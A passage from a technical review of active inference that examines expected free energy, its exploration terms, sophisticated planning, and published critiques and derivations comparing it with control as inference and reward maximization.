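| How often the sign is right | Risk of reading | Ambiguity | Information gain | G of reading | G of then opening the indicated door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | −3.000 |
| 80% | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | −0.193 | −1.700 |
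| 60% | −0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | −0.020 | −0.073 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.807 |

When the sign is right 80% of the time, the agent still reads it and opens the door it indicates. If the sign is no better than chance, reading it has the same value as waiting.

The 60% row is odd because the agent opens a door to gain information it can't use. An agent that follows this sign wins with probability 0.6, so its expected log preference is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−6) = −0.6, which is worse than waiting. But opening the door also tells the agent where the prize was. That information is worth 0.673 nats, which is just enough to make the agent open the door, even though the game is then over.

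This follows from treating information as valuable in itself and counting one nat of information as equal to one nat of preference. If the designer doubled the log preferences to +6 and −12, opening the door would have a G of 0.527 and the agent would wait. Sajid and colleagues say that active inference needs no separate parameter to weight exploration against reward, though they add that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. The scale of the preferences is such a precision, and the designer has to choose it.

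### What remains when a term is removed

Several older objectives are what is left of G without one or more of its terms.

| Removed | What remains | Where researchers use it | Effect on the two-door agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Expected log preference | Expected utility theory, reinforcement learning | Waiting and reading the sign tie |
| Preferences | Information gain | Design of experiments, artificial curiosity | Reading a reliable sign and opening a door blind tie |
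| Ambiguity | Risk | KL control in engineering | A random sign is as attractive as a reliable one |
| Ambiguity and preferences | Negative entropy of the forecast | Maximum entropy methods | Any action with an unpredictable result beats waiting |

The table is for an agent that looks one step ahead. An agent that plans two steps ahead using only expected log preference would read a reliable sign, because reading it leads to a win.

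KL control leaves out ambiguity, which makes sense when the agent observes the state directly, because then there is none. Even then, it differs from maximizing expected utility. For the animal whose preference distribution gives 0.8 to seeds and 0.2 to nuts, a dispenser that always gives seeds has a risk of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. A dispenser that gives seeds four times in five and nuts otherwise has a risk of 0. The animal would choose the mixed dispenser, even though it prefers seeds.

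When there is no ambiguity and the agent has no preferences, it minimizes G by maximizing the entropy of its predicted states, making them as varied as possible. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping the agent's options open, because it commits the agent as little as possible to a particular sequence of states.

In 2020, Friston and colleagues presented these reductions as evidence that active inference is general, and claimed that most, and arguably all, accounts of optimal behavior are special cases of it. The reductions show how G is related to other objectives, but they are weak evidence that G is the right sum, because any sum contains its own terms as special cases.

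### Preferences over states or observations

The two-door agent has preferences over observations, such as seeing the prize. A designer can instead define preferences over hidden states, as Da Costa and colleagues do. Risk is then KL[Q(s|a) ‖ C(s)], the distance between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. The ambiguity term stays the same.

Champion and colleagues show that G with preferences over states is an upper bound on G with preferences over observations. The proof assumes that the preferred states would produce the preferred observations, but sometimes no preferences over states would do so. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other one 40%. An agent wants to see the first observation 80% of the time. No mixture of states can produce it more than 60% of the time, and solving for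 the matching preferences over states gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Agents with either kind of preference still work, but a designer can't always convert preferences over observations into preferences over states.

The choice can change behavior. Suppose the two-door agent has equal preferences for all states in which both doors are closed. Waiting and reading the sign both leave the prize where it is, so they have the same risk over states. Waiting has no ambiguity because the agent sees nothing wherever the prize is. Reading a fully reliable sign has none either, because the prize's location determines what the agent sees, so both actions have a G of −0.693. Reading a sign that is right 80% of the time is ambiguous, which raises G to −0.193, so an agent that looks one step ahead would wait instead.

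The information gain is still in the formula. Seeing nothing is compatible with both locations of the prize, while each message from a reliable sign is compatible with only one. Equal preferences for the states therefore make "nothing" twice as probable as either message in the implied preferences over observations. This gives seeing nothing an advantage of ln 2, which exactly cancels the information gain from the reliable sign.

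### Learning by counting

An agent that doesn't know how reliable the sign is can learn by keeping a count for each combination of message and prize location. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of the likelihood. When the agent sees a message and knows where the prize is, it adds 1 to the matching count. If it is unsure where the prize is, it divides the 1 between the locations according to its beliefs. To estimate the probability of a message given a prize location, it divides the message's count for that location by the location's total.

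Suppose both counts for a prize on the left start at 1. The agent then estimates that the sign would be right half the time. After three games in which the prize was on the left and the sign said so, the counts are 4 and 1, and the estimate is 0.8. Counts of 40 and 10 also give 0.8, but one more observation would hardly change that estimate. The expected information gain about the likelihood, called *novelty*, reflects this difference. It is 0.193 nats for counts of 1 and 1, 0.084 for 4 and 1, and about 0.010 for 40 and 10.

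When the agent calculates G, it subtracts both novelty and information gain about the state. If it has never tested a sign, so that all counts are 1, reading the sign gives it no information about the prize. Because of novelty, reading it still has a G of −0.193, about as low as reading a sign the agent knows is right 80% of the time. However, the agent learns how reliable the sign is only if it later finds out where the prize was.

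In 2020, Friston and colleagues tested the effect of novelty with a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave it a mild shock. The rat did not know which ones, and had no preference about where to be. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square, because each visit raised the counts there and made the square less interesting. Without the novelty term, the rat went back to its starting square after one move and stayed there. The researchers then gave it a preference for the center of the maze. Within four runs of eight moves each, it had learned enough to plan the shortest safe path there, and it explored only the part of the maze it needed.

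The 2025 formulation adds information gain about which of several models is correct. The player in Friston and colleagues' study has to choose a color, and it can look at three colored balls, one at a time. If the center ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the color of the left ball, and if it is blue, the color of the right ball. The player doesn't know this rule, but it has a list of 81 candidates (79 of them distinct) and can use its counts to calculate how probable each one is. Its score is now

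G = −(expected log preference) − (gain about states) − (gain about parameters) − (gain about models)

The player calculates the gain about models only for its next action, because doing so for a longer plan would require updating its counts at every imagined step. It adopts a rule when the log odds for the rule reach 16, meaning odds of about nine million to one.

In 64 simulated games, the full version of the player took an average of 19.4 trials to find the rule. With only the information gain about states, it took an average of 28.5. With no information gain, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games. In one game, the full version adopted a wrong rule after only six trials.

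Information gain clearly helps the player find the rule, but the study does not test how G balances learning against winning. Friston and colleagues made the player's preferences uninformative until it had adopted a rule, so a player without information gain had nothing to guide it and acted at random. The threshold, not G, determined when the player stopped exploring and began trying to win. The player also started with a list that included the correct rule. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that learning the rest of the model is a larger problem, which they leave unsolved.

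### Planning for what it will learn

Like "cue, then left" in the T-maze, the fixed plan "read the sign, then open the left door" wins only half the time. Counting the information once gives this plan a G of 0.807, the same as opening the left door immediately. The agent in the example still reads the sign because it values the information, and then uses the message to decide what to do.

This doesn't always work. Suppose that reading the sign is slightly unpleasant, with a log preference of −1. The G of reading it is now 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, so an agent that looks one step ahead waits. Considering fixed two-step plans doesn't help, because every plan that includes opening a door still loses half the time.

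*Sophisticated inference*, which Friston and colleagues set out in 2020, solves this problem. They take the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes someone who has beliefs about beliefs. The agent imagines each observation that an action might produce, updates its beliefs as if it had made that observation, and works out what it would do next. The score of an action a₁ includes the expected score of the action a₂ that follows:

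G(a₁) = risk(a₁) + ambiguity(a₁) + E[G(a₂)]

The expectation averages over the observations a₁ might produce and the actions the agent would choose after each one. G(a₂) has the same form, so the calculation repeats until it reaches the planning horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Reading the unpleasant sign first has a G of 0.307. Whichever message appears, the agent can then open the correct door, with a G of −3. The total is −2.693, while waiting twice has a total of 0, so the agent reads the sign. This calculation assumes that the agent will certainly take the best second action. Da Costa and colleagues analyze a version with this assumption and prove that it can match an optimal reward maximizer under certain conditions. In the 2020 version, the agent averages over its possible second actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities, which makes the total slightly higher.

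Friston and colleagues ran a similar test in a T-maze with a reward in one arm, a shock in the other, and a cue that was right 95% of the time. A simulated rat had two moves in each of 32 trials. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, and the rat could learn this by keeping counts that updated its beliefs at the start of each trial. A sophisticated rat that planned two moves ahead kept visiting the cue until trial 16, then began going straight to the left arm. A rat that planned only one move ahead switched at trial 10 and did slightly better. When the researchers made the cue mildly unpleasant, the sophisticated rat still visited it and switched at trial 12, but the other rat never left the center and got no reward.

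The sophisticated rat both looks further ahead and adapts its second move to what it has learned, so we can't tell from that comparison which difference helps. In the two-door example, an agent with fixed two-step plans would still avoid the unpleasant sign, so the benefit there comes from adapting the second move.

Looking further ahead also helps when there is nothing to learn. In another test, Friston and colleagues told the rat where the shocks were in the 64-square maze and gave it a preference for the center. When it planned fewer than four moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of unpleasant squares close to the center. When it planned four moves ahead, it found a way around and reached the center in eight moves, sometimes moving away from it on the way. The researchers left information gain out of this test, so the result shows the value of planning ahead, which is not specific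 to active inference.

### A growing tree of plans

The number of fixed plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with four actions has 16 plans of two steps and more than a million plans of ten steps. Sophisticated inference produces even more paths, because it branches for every possible observation as well as every action. For the maze, with five actions and 64 squares, Friston and colleagues count about 10¹⁰ potential paths over four moves and 10¹⁵ over six.

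The simulated rat keeps its search manageable by abandoning any branch whose probability falls below 1/16, either because the observation is unlikely or because the rat would be unlikely to choose the action. It then has to evaluate only several hundred paths, which takes a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

The reduction is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because nearly all of the 10¹⁰ paths require the rat to jump between distant squares. If each move has only one possible result, as seems to be the case in this maze, five actions over four moves give just 625 possible paths. Friston and colleagues describe the problems they solved as "rather trivial", and the search would be much harder in a world where many outcomes were about equally likely.

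Pruning can also make an agent overlook rare dangers. If a cue is right 95% of the time, the chance that it is wrong is below 1/16, so the agent doesn't consider what would happen after a mistake. It still counts the immediate harm of being wrong when it averages over outcomes. This makes no difference in a maze where the second move is the last, but it could matter a great deal for an agent whose unlikely mistakes had lasting consequences.

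Da Costa and colleagues list other ways to reduce the search. An agent can sample promising branches with Monte Carlo tree search, divide a problem into levels so that each level has fewer choices, or train a neural network to propose plans. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same methods because a reward maximizer that plans over its beliefs has to search the same kind of tree.

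## Does expected free energy follow from Bayesian inference?

The two-door agent reads the sign because the formula for G includes the 0.693 nats of information the agent will gain. A reinforcement learning researcher can produce the same behavior by adding a bonus for information to the reward. Active inference researchers often call such bonuses ad hoc. They say that curiosity in their theory emerges from a single principle: agents minimize free energy, so when they plan, they minimize the free energy they expect in the future. This is an advantage only if G is the free energy of the future, and Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that it is not.

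### The free energy of a future observation

The usual argument for G starts from an agent's prior beliefs about which plans it will follow. According to the free energy principle, everything about the agent, including these beliefs, changes to minimize free energy. An agent that expected to follow plans that raise its free energy would not be a free-energy-minimizing agent. The only consistent prior belief is therefore that it will choose plans that minimize free energy in the future.

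Even if every step of this is right, it leaves open which formula measures the free energy of an observation that the agent has not made yet. Millidge and colleagues ask for a formula with the two properties that make F useful. It should measure the distance between the agent's posterior belief and its model, so that minimizing it improves the belief. It should also be an upper bound on the surprise of future observations, because surprise is what the principle says all systems keep low. They get such a formula by keeping F as it is and averaging over the observations that the agent predicts after action a:

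F_future(a) = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o,s)]

Here P̃ is a biased copy of the agent's model, in which preferred observations are more probable than they really are. In the same notation,

G(a) = E[ln Q(s|a) − ln P̃(o,s)]

The first formula contains the belief that the agent will have after the observation, and the second contains the belief it has before. Subtracting one from the other gives

F_future(a) − G(a) = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s|a)]

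and the right-hand side is the expected information gain. So G is the free energy of the future with the information gain taken off. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity in G is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

How an agent that minimized F_future would behave depends on where its preferences enter P̃. If they are a distribution over observations, as for the two-door agent, then P̃(o,s) = C(o)Q(s|o). The two copies of Q(s|o) cancel, leaving

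F_future(a) = −E[ln C(o)]

This is the negative expected log preference. The agent looks one step ahead and maximizes expected reward, where the reward is ln C, and it places no value on information.

Millidge and colleagues also write the formula with the preferences in the likelihood:

F_future(a) = −E[ln P̃(o|s)] + information gain

Now information counts against an action. In their words, this agent "tries to maximize its reward while trying to explore as little as possible". The penalty is the same one that F puts on any change of belief. It is a sensible safeguard after the agent has made an observation, because it stops the agent from reading too much into the data. But when the agent is planning, it can avoid the penalty by avoiding observations that would change its beliefs.

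For example, if an agent has no preferences, its P̃ is its ordinary model, and F_future is the entropy of the observations it predicts. F_future is 0.693 for reading a sign, whether the sign is reliable or random, and zero for waiting, so the agent waits, like the agent that stays in the dark room.

The two formulas also differ as bounds on expected surprise. F_future is an upper bound, so an agent that lowers it far enough must also lower the surprise. When the agent's posterior beliefs are accurate, G is a lower bound, and the agent can reduce it by widening the gap between the two without changing the surprise. For example, waiting and reading a reliable sign are equally surprising to the two-door agent under its preferences, but their values of G differ by 0.693.

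G can also be derived from the distribution of states that a system settles into over the long run. Millidge and colleagues point out that this derivation starts from a different quantity, the Gibbs free energy, and therefore requires an explanation of why an agent should minimize that quantity.

They acknowledge that their analysis treats each time step separately and leaves out learning. They suspect that balancing exploration and exploitation optimally requires a model of several connected time steps, including how the agent will use what it learns. They also allow that the original, continuous-time version of the free energy principle may contain a deeper connection. They say that none of their findings count against using G as an objective.

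### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future:

FEEF(a) = KL[Q(o,s|a) ‖ P̃(o,s)]

This is the distance between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. They show that it splits into two parts:

FEEF(a) = E[KL[Q(o|s) ‖ C(o)]] − information gain

The second part is the same information gain as in G, but here it follows from the idea, plausible in its own right, that an agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants. Another advantage is that the formula reduces to F once the agent has made an observation, provided that the agent does not wish the present were different. One objective can therefore cover both perception and planning, whereas G needs a separate objective for perception. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could even argue that the free energy principle requires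 this objective.

They recommend it as a fairly straightforward substitute for G. But it can change what an agent does. Substituting C(o)Q(s|o) for P̃ once more leaves KL[Q(o|a) ‖ C(o)], which is G without its ambiguity term. For the two-door agent, leaving out the same constant as before, this gives:

| Action | F_future | G | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
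| Read a reliable sign | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Read a sign that is right 80% of the time | 0 | −0.193 | −0.693 |
| Read a random sign | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Open a door | 1.5 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

As under KL control, the new agent favors reading a sign whether or not the sign is useful. Millidge and colleagues note that their objective draws an agent toward states in which it is less certain what it will observe, and they count this as a second kind of exploration, but in this problem it only draws the agent toward noise.

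Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, generalizes the point by distinguishing "evidence" objectives from "divergence" objectives. An agent with an evidence objective seeks the observations that are most probable under its preferences, while an agent with a divergence objective tries to match its observations to the whole preference distribution. The animal that prefers seeds would sometimes eat nuts only if it had a divergence objective. Matching a distribution requires some variety, so a divergence objective rewards entropy in the predicted observations. Because that entropy is the sum of the information gain and the ambiguity, divergence objectives produce curiosity, unlike evidence objectives.

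Curiosity can be derived from the assumption that agents match distributions, but that assumption does not follow from Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference determines what an agent should believe, given a model and some data, but not whether an animal that prefers seeds should sometimes eat nuts. The derived objective also favors noise, which G avoids only because it adds the ambiguity term.

### Control as inference

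Reinforcement learning researchers have their own way to treat decisions as inference. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) presents it in the same notation as active inference to compare the two.

Control as inference begins with an ordinary model of states, actions and observations, which contains no goals. It then adds a variable O for each time step, which equals 1 if that step was optimal. The probability of this depends on the reward:

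P(O = 1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

A probability can't be above 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. A designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it must have taken.

Suppose two actions, with rewards of 0 and −1, are equally probable beforehand. Their probabilities of being optimal are 1 and 0.37. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent took the first action, given that its action was optimal, is 1/1.37, or 73%. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, this rises to over 99.99%. Nobody ever observes O. Assuming it lets the designer treat choosing the best action as inferring which action the agent took, given that things went well.

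In larger problems the agent can't compute this posterior exactly. It uses an approximate distribution Q and minimizes a bound with four terms:

L = −E[r(s,a)] + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|s′,a′)] + E[KL[Q(a|s) ‖ P(a|s)]] − E[ln P(o|s)]

where s′ and a′ are the previous state and action. The first term is the expected reward with its sign reversed.

The second term measures how far the agent's beliefs about states depart from what its model predicts. Researchers usually set it to zero by requiring the two to agree. To see why, suppose that a safe action has a reward of −1, and that a gamble has a reward of 0 half the time and −10 otherwise. The gamble is much worse on average, with an expected reward of −5. But the probability that the outcome is "optimal" is about 0.5 for the gamble and 0.37 for the safe action. An agent that conditions on an optimal outcome assigns a 58% probability to having gambled,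 because it assumes that the gamble paid off. If the agent's beliefs about outcomes have to match its model, the probability of gambling falls to about 2%.

The third term measures how far the agent's choices depart from its prior over actions. If that prior is uniform, minimizing the term keeps the actions varied, which adds some random exploration and makes learning more stable. The term is absent if the agent infers a fixed plan instead of a policy. The fourth term is the ambiguity, which appears only when the agent can't observe the state directly.

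### Value in a likelihood or in a prior

In this comparison, the two frameworks differ mainly in where they put value. Control as inference puts it in the likelihood of an extra variable and leaves the model of the world unbiased. Active inference instead biases the agent's prior over observations toward the ones it wants, without adding a variable.

Millidge and colleagues prove that an unusual active inference agent has exactly the same objective as control as inference in an MDP, where the state is fully observed. They move the agent's preferences from the prior over observations to the likelihood, P̃(o|s), and set this equal to the likelihood of optimality. The agent may be in a POMDP, but its observation model now encodes value and can no longer describe which observations each state produces. Moving the preferences also removes the information gain, so the theorem does not cover active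 inference in its usual form.

Bayes' rule explains why. Since P(o|s) = P(o)P(s|o)/P(s), the negative log of a likelihood is

−ln P(o|s) = −ln P(o) − [ln P(s|o) − ln P(s)]

and the bracket, once averaged, is the information gain. A preference for certain values of P(o) and a preference for certain values of P(o|s) therefore differ by exactly this term. Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference supports exploration directed at what the agent doesn't know, and that control as inference provides only random exploration.

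They also say that the ambiguity term is absent from the active inference objective. This is true of the formula with information gain, but G is also risk plus ambiguity, so the contrast depends on how one groups the terms. A comparison that does not depend on grouping is possible for single plans. If the reward is the log preference and beliefs about states match the model, then

G(a) = L(a) − H[Q(o|a)]

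which means that the objectives differ by the entropy of the predicted observations. For the two-door agent, L is 0 for waiting and for reading a reliable sign, 0.50 for a sign that is right 80% of the time, and 0.69 for a random one. An agent that minimizes L for one step avoids bad signs but has no reason to seek out a good one.

Millidge and colleagues also see a philosophical difference. Control as inference fits the common view in machine learning that perception should represent the world accurately and that control should then use that representation. In active inference, a biased model guides both perception and control. They associate this approach with theories that treat perception and action as one continuous loop.

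In practice the difference is smaller. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* points out that an agent with only a biased model would find it hard to predict what its actions would really do, and adds that G itself seems to require two models. The two-door agent keeps the two models separate, because it uses its preferences only to score its forecasts.

### A unifying view

In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) argue that the two frameworks are equivalent when costs depend on observations. They regard the optimality variable as merely a way to turn any cost function into a log likelihood. In their version, the agent treats its goals as measurements from the future.

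Suppose a heating controller has readings of 17.8, 18.1 and 18.0 degrees from the last three minutes, and its owner wants 20 degrees for the next three. The controller can treat the three targets as imaginary future readings. It can then work out the room's actual temperature from the real readings (state estimation) and which heater settings would produce the imaginary ones (control). Both tasks use the same free energy, and only the meaning of the measurement error changes, from the noise in the sensor for past readings to how much the owner minds missing the target for future ones.

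Imohiosen and colleagues test this on a system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, and recover the standard solution from control theory. Their result seems to contradict the other comparison because the two papers define "active inference" differently. Imohiosen and colleagues define it as minimizing variational free energy over future time steps. That objective is much closer to F_future than to G, and they do not discuss information gain. They therefore show that control as inference matches the version of active inference that has no special term for curiosity.

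Their example could not have shown the difference anyway. In a linear system with fixed Gaussian noise, the agent learns the same amount from its measurements whichever plan it follows, so adding an information gain term would not change its choice.

### Adding priors to recover G

Since 2025, a group at Eindhoven University of Technology has tried to repair the derivation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* accepts that ordinary variational free energy does not lead to G and changes the model instead. In addition to its preferences, the agent receives three "epistemic priors". In the notation used here, where a now stands for a whole plan and θ for the unknown parameters of the model, these are

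P(a) ∝ exp(H[Q(s|a)])

P(s) ∝ exp(−E[H[Q(o|s,θ)]])

P(o,s) ∝ exp(KL[Q(θ|o,s) ‖ Q(θ|s)])

The first favors plans that could lead to many different future states. A plan with two equally likely results gets twice the weight of a plan with one certain result, because exp(0.693) = 2. The second favors states with predictable observations, so a place with a reliable sign gets twice the weight of a place with a random one. The third favors observations that give the agent information about its parameters. An observation from which the agent can tell which of two equally probable parameter values is correct gets twice the weight of an uninformative observation.

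The paper's main theorem concerns an agent whose beliefs factorize in a certain way. If it has these priors, its variational free energy is

F = E[G(a)] + complexity + constant

The complexity is the distance between the agent's beliefs about the future and what its original model predicts. It can't be negative, so apart from the constant, F is an upper bound on the expected value of G. The agent minimizes F by giving each plan a probability proportional to

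P₀(a) exp(−G(a) − K(a))

where P₀(a) is the plan's original prior probability and K(a) its complexity. When beliefs match the model and all plans start out equal, this is the softmax rule from the two-door example with γ = 1. That rule, which earlier papers had largely stipulated, is now the solution to an inference problem.

The proof works backward from this result. The researchers write out the free energy, separate the terms that make up G, and choose the three priors so that the remainder is constant. They acknowledge that the priors do not encode intuitive preferences and were chosen to produce this decomposition.

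These priors are also unusual because they depend on Q, the distribution that inference is supposed to find. The agent therefore has to search for beliefs consistent with the priors those beliefs imply. The researchers report that standard optimization reliably found such beliefs in every environment they tested.

### Writing the priors as entropy corrections

Two further papers clarify what these priors contribute. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) shows that adding a preliminary version of the priors to the model has the same effect as adding entropy terms to the free energy of the unchanged model. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for the final version and describes the result as an exact algebraic identity.

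Nuijten and colleagues also show that the epistemic priors are not sufficient for planning. Ordinary inference lets an agent's beliefs lean toward lucky outcomes that its policy can't bring about, as in the gamble above. They therefore add a second correction, which Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which penalizes uncertainty about actions. This gives a family of objectives:

| Objective | Entropies added to F at each step |
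|---|---|
| Ordinary inference (KL control) | none |
| Expected-reward planning | H(a\|s′) |
| Risk-minimizing planning | H(a\|s′) − H(s\|s′,a) |
| Planning with G | H(a\|s′) − H(s\|s′,a) + 2H(o\|s,θ) − H(o\|s) |

In the second row, the free energy reduces to expected reward if all actions have the same prior probability and the agent's beliefs about transitions match its model. The last two terms in the fourth row combine two incentives. One copy of H(o|s,θ) penalizes ambiguity. The other copy minus H(o|s) is the negative of the novelty, so the agent gains by learning about its parameters.

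As the table shows, neither active inference nor reward maximization is plain Bayesian inference, because both need a correction. Nuijten and colleagues say that only the choice of correction is specific to active inference, and that nothing in the generative model or the roles of its variables requires a particular correction.

The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results shows how much depends on the priors. In 2025, the terms for observations came to H(o|s,θ) alone, which penalizes ambiguity but does not reward novelty. Compare a sign that the agent has never tested, so that any reliability is equally likely, with a sign it knows is right 80% of the time. The observation terms are

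| Sign | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Known to be right 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Known to be random | 0.69 | 0.69 |

and lower is better. The agent in the 2026 version wants to find out about the untested sign, while for the 2025 agent these terms give no reason to choose it over the 80% sign. Both are variational free energies with epistemic priors. The agent became curious about its parameters when the researchers revised the priors.

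The theorems identify the objective exactly, but they don't guarantee that an agent will find its minimum. The corrections require the agent to minimize over some quantities while maximizing over others. The usual convergence guarantees for this type of algorithm don't apply, and Nuijten and colleagues had to slow the updates down by an amount they chose separately for each environment. They also hold the agent's beliefs about θ fixed while it plans, so that the novelty of each step adds up properly.

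### Does this derive curiosity or assume it?

The claim that curiosity emerges from a single principle assumes that an agent which minimizes variational free energy must also minimize expected free energy, G. The theorems prove only the weaker result that one can write G as a variational free energy.

Any score J(a) for plans can be put in this form. If the agent's model includes a prior proportional to exp(−J(a)), the agent minimizes its free energy by giving plans probabilities proportional to exp(−J(a)), adjusted for whatever else is in the model. For example, if J counts the red objects that the agent expects not to see, the prior favors plans that the agent expects to reveal more of them. Variational inference then produces a preference for red objects, but only because the prior already contained it. The epistemic priors apply the same construction to the terms of G.

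A defender could reply that they are less arbitrary than a prior about red objects, because they refer only to the agent's own uncertainty and so the same three formulas work in every environment. That is a good reason to prefer them to bonuses designed for particular tasks. But a reinforcement learning bonus for information gain is equally general, so this gives active inference no advantage over it.

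The repairs also let engineers minimize G with the standard tools of variational inference and switch each correction on or off to see what it does. When the Eindhoven researchers removed the epistemic priors, their agents stopped visiting the cue in a T-maze. The researchers conclude that the priors are necessary for this kind of information seeking, but a reward maximizer whose policy depends on its beliefs visits the cue without any epistemic prior. The agents the researchers compared choose actions according to their location or follow fixed plans, and neither kind can plan to react to what the cue shows.

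Champion and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, find a related problem within the theory. Researchers use four formulas for G: information gain with expected log preference, risk over observations with ambiguity, risk over states with ambiguity, and an entropy with an expected energy. Many papers treat these as interchangeable. Champion and colleagues examine two definitions from which all four might follow. The first yields all four, but nobody had justified it, and it allows only those preferences over observations that the agent's likelihood could produce. The second has a justification but yields only the last two formulas, so it does not yield the information gain formula, in which curiosity appears as a separate term.

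A researcher who uses G therefore has to choose between a definition that has all the familiar properties and one that is supported by an argument. G can still be a good objective, but researchers have to justify it as they would any reward function, by how well it describes animals or guides machines.

### Can physics supply the missing step?

Friston hopes, more ambitiously, to derive agents from physics, so that nobody has to choose an objective. The argument, as Millidge lays it out, starts with a system that drifts under steady forces and random jolts and settles into a steady state, in which the probability of each configuration no longer changes. One can then describe the system's average motion as partly a descent toward less surprising states and partly a circulation among equally surprising ones. Next, one divides the system into internal states, external states and a boundary called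 a Markov blanket. Given the state of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent. Finally, one interprets the internal states as encoding a belief about the external ones. With a Gaussian approximation, the internal states then appear to minimize variational free energy.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai disputed several steps in this argument. They found that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways, and that a crucial rewriting of the equations of motion is not generally correct without extra assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original form of the lemma that connects the motion to free energy. Where the lemma does hold, it implies that the belief encoded by the internal states already equals the true conditional distribution of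 the external states. They argued that this does not sufficiently justify interpreting the motion as Bayesian inference, but they did not claim to have ruled out the general idea.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), treating the critique as one of an early formulation. They focused on which kinds of circulating flow can connect the parts of a system with a Markov blanket, and on the difference between exact and approximate inference. Their reply clarifies the principle's assumptions, but it also makes the principle more conditional than suggested by the claim that it covers anything that persists.

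In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, with Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, then examined how often the assumptions hold in linear systems with random noise, which are about the simplest the theory could cover. The conditions on the Markov blanket and the circulating flows held only for a narrow range of parameters. Systems that met them had a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

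Aguilera and colleagues also objected to a step that treats the motion of a system's average state as the average of the system's motions. A slow thermometer shows why these can differ. When the air is at 20 degrees, the reading depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Averaging the readings from all such times discards that history, so we can't use the average to work out how the reading is changing on any one occasion. They found that the two quantities differ in general, even in linear systems.

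Friston and colleagues have since restated the principle in terms of whole paths through time, in *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things* (2023). In this version, only certain kinds of system have internal states that can be interpreted as inferring what is outside them. Systems in a smaller class, called "strange", can also be described as inferring their own actions, and the paper attributes apparent agency to these systems.

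## When do the two accounts choose the same actions?

The main theorems on when an agent that minimizes expected free energy, G, behaves like a reward maximizer come from Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference*. A later version of the paper appeared in 2023 as *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Da Costa and colleagues build the agent's preferences from a reward function and then make those preferences stronger and stronger. In the limit, an agent that uses sophisticated inference maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. The standard scheme, which compares fixed plans, is guaranteed to do so only when the agent looks one step ahead.

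### Turning rewards into preferences

Suppose each state s has a reward R(s). Da Costa and colleagues define the preference distribution as

C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

where β is a positive number. Taking logarithms gives ln C(s) = βR(s) + constant, so the log preference for a state is its reward multiplied by β. Rewards at successive steps add up, so the preferred probability of a whole sequence of states is the product of the probabilities at each step.

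β controls how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If one state has a reward of 1 and the only other state has a reward of 0, C gives the rewarding state a probability of 0.731 at β = 1, 0.881 at β = 2 and 0.993 at β = 5. In physics, the same formula describes how a system spreads over its possible energies, and β is the inverse of the temperature. The limit in which β goes to infinity is therefore the zero-temperature limit. Doubling the two-door agent's log preferences, as in the earlier example, amounts to raising β from 1 to 2.

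In an MDP the agent observes the state, so there is no ambiguity and G is only the risk:

G(a) = KL[Q(s|a) ‖ C(s)] = −βE[R(s)] − H[Q(s|a)] + constant

The constant is the same for every action, so the agent maximizes β times its expected reward, plus the entropy of the states it predicts. Dividing by β gives entropy a weight of 1/β relative to reward. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* arrives at the same expression and interprets this weight as how far the agent may spread out around the behavior that would maximize reward.

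Raising β can change which action has the lowest G, whereas raising γ, the precision in the softmax function, only makes the agent more likely to choose whichever action has the lowest G.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. The agent knows the reward of every state and the probability that each action will lead to each state. If it can't observe the state directly, it has to compute the exact Bayesian posterior. The theorems also assume that β goes to infinity.

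Some of these assumptions are less restrictive than they look. A reward that depends on the agent's last action fits the framework if the state includes that action. The theorems also hold without a discount factor, since a finite sum of finite rewards is finite.

A more serious assumption is that the agent already knows the transitions and rewards. Engineers would call this kind of problem stochastic control, and many would reserve "reinforcement learning" for cases where the agent has to discover the transitions or the rewards from experience. An active inference agent can learn both by keeping counts, but the theorems don't cover how much reward it collects while learning.

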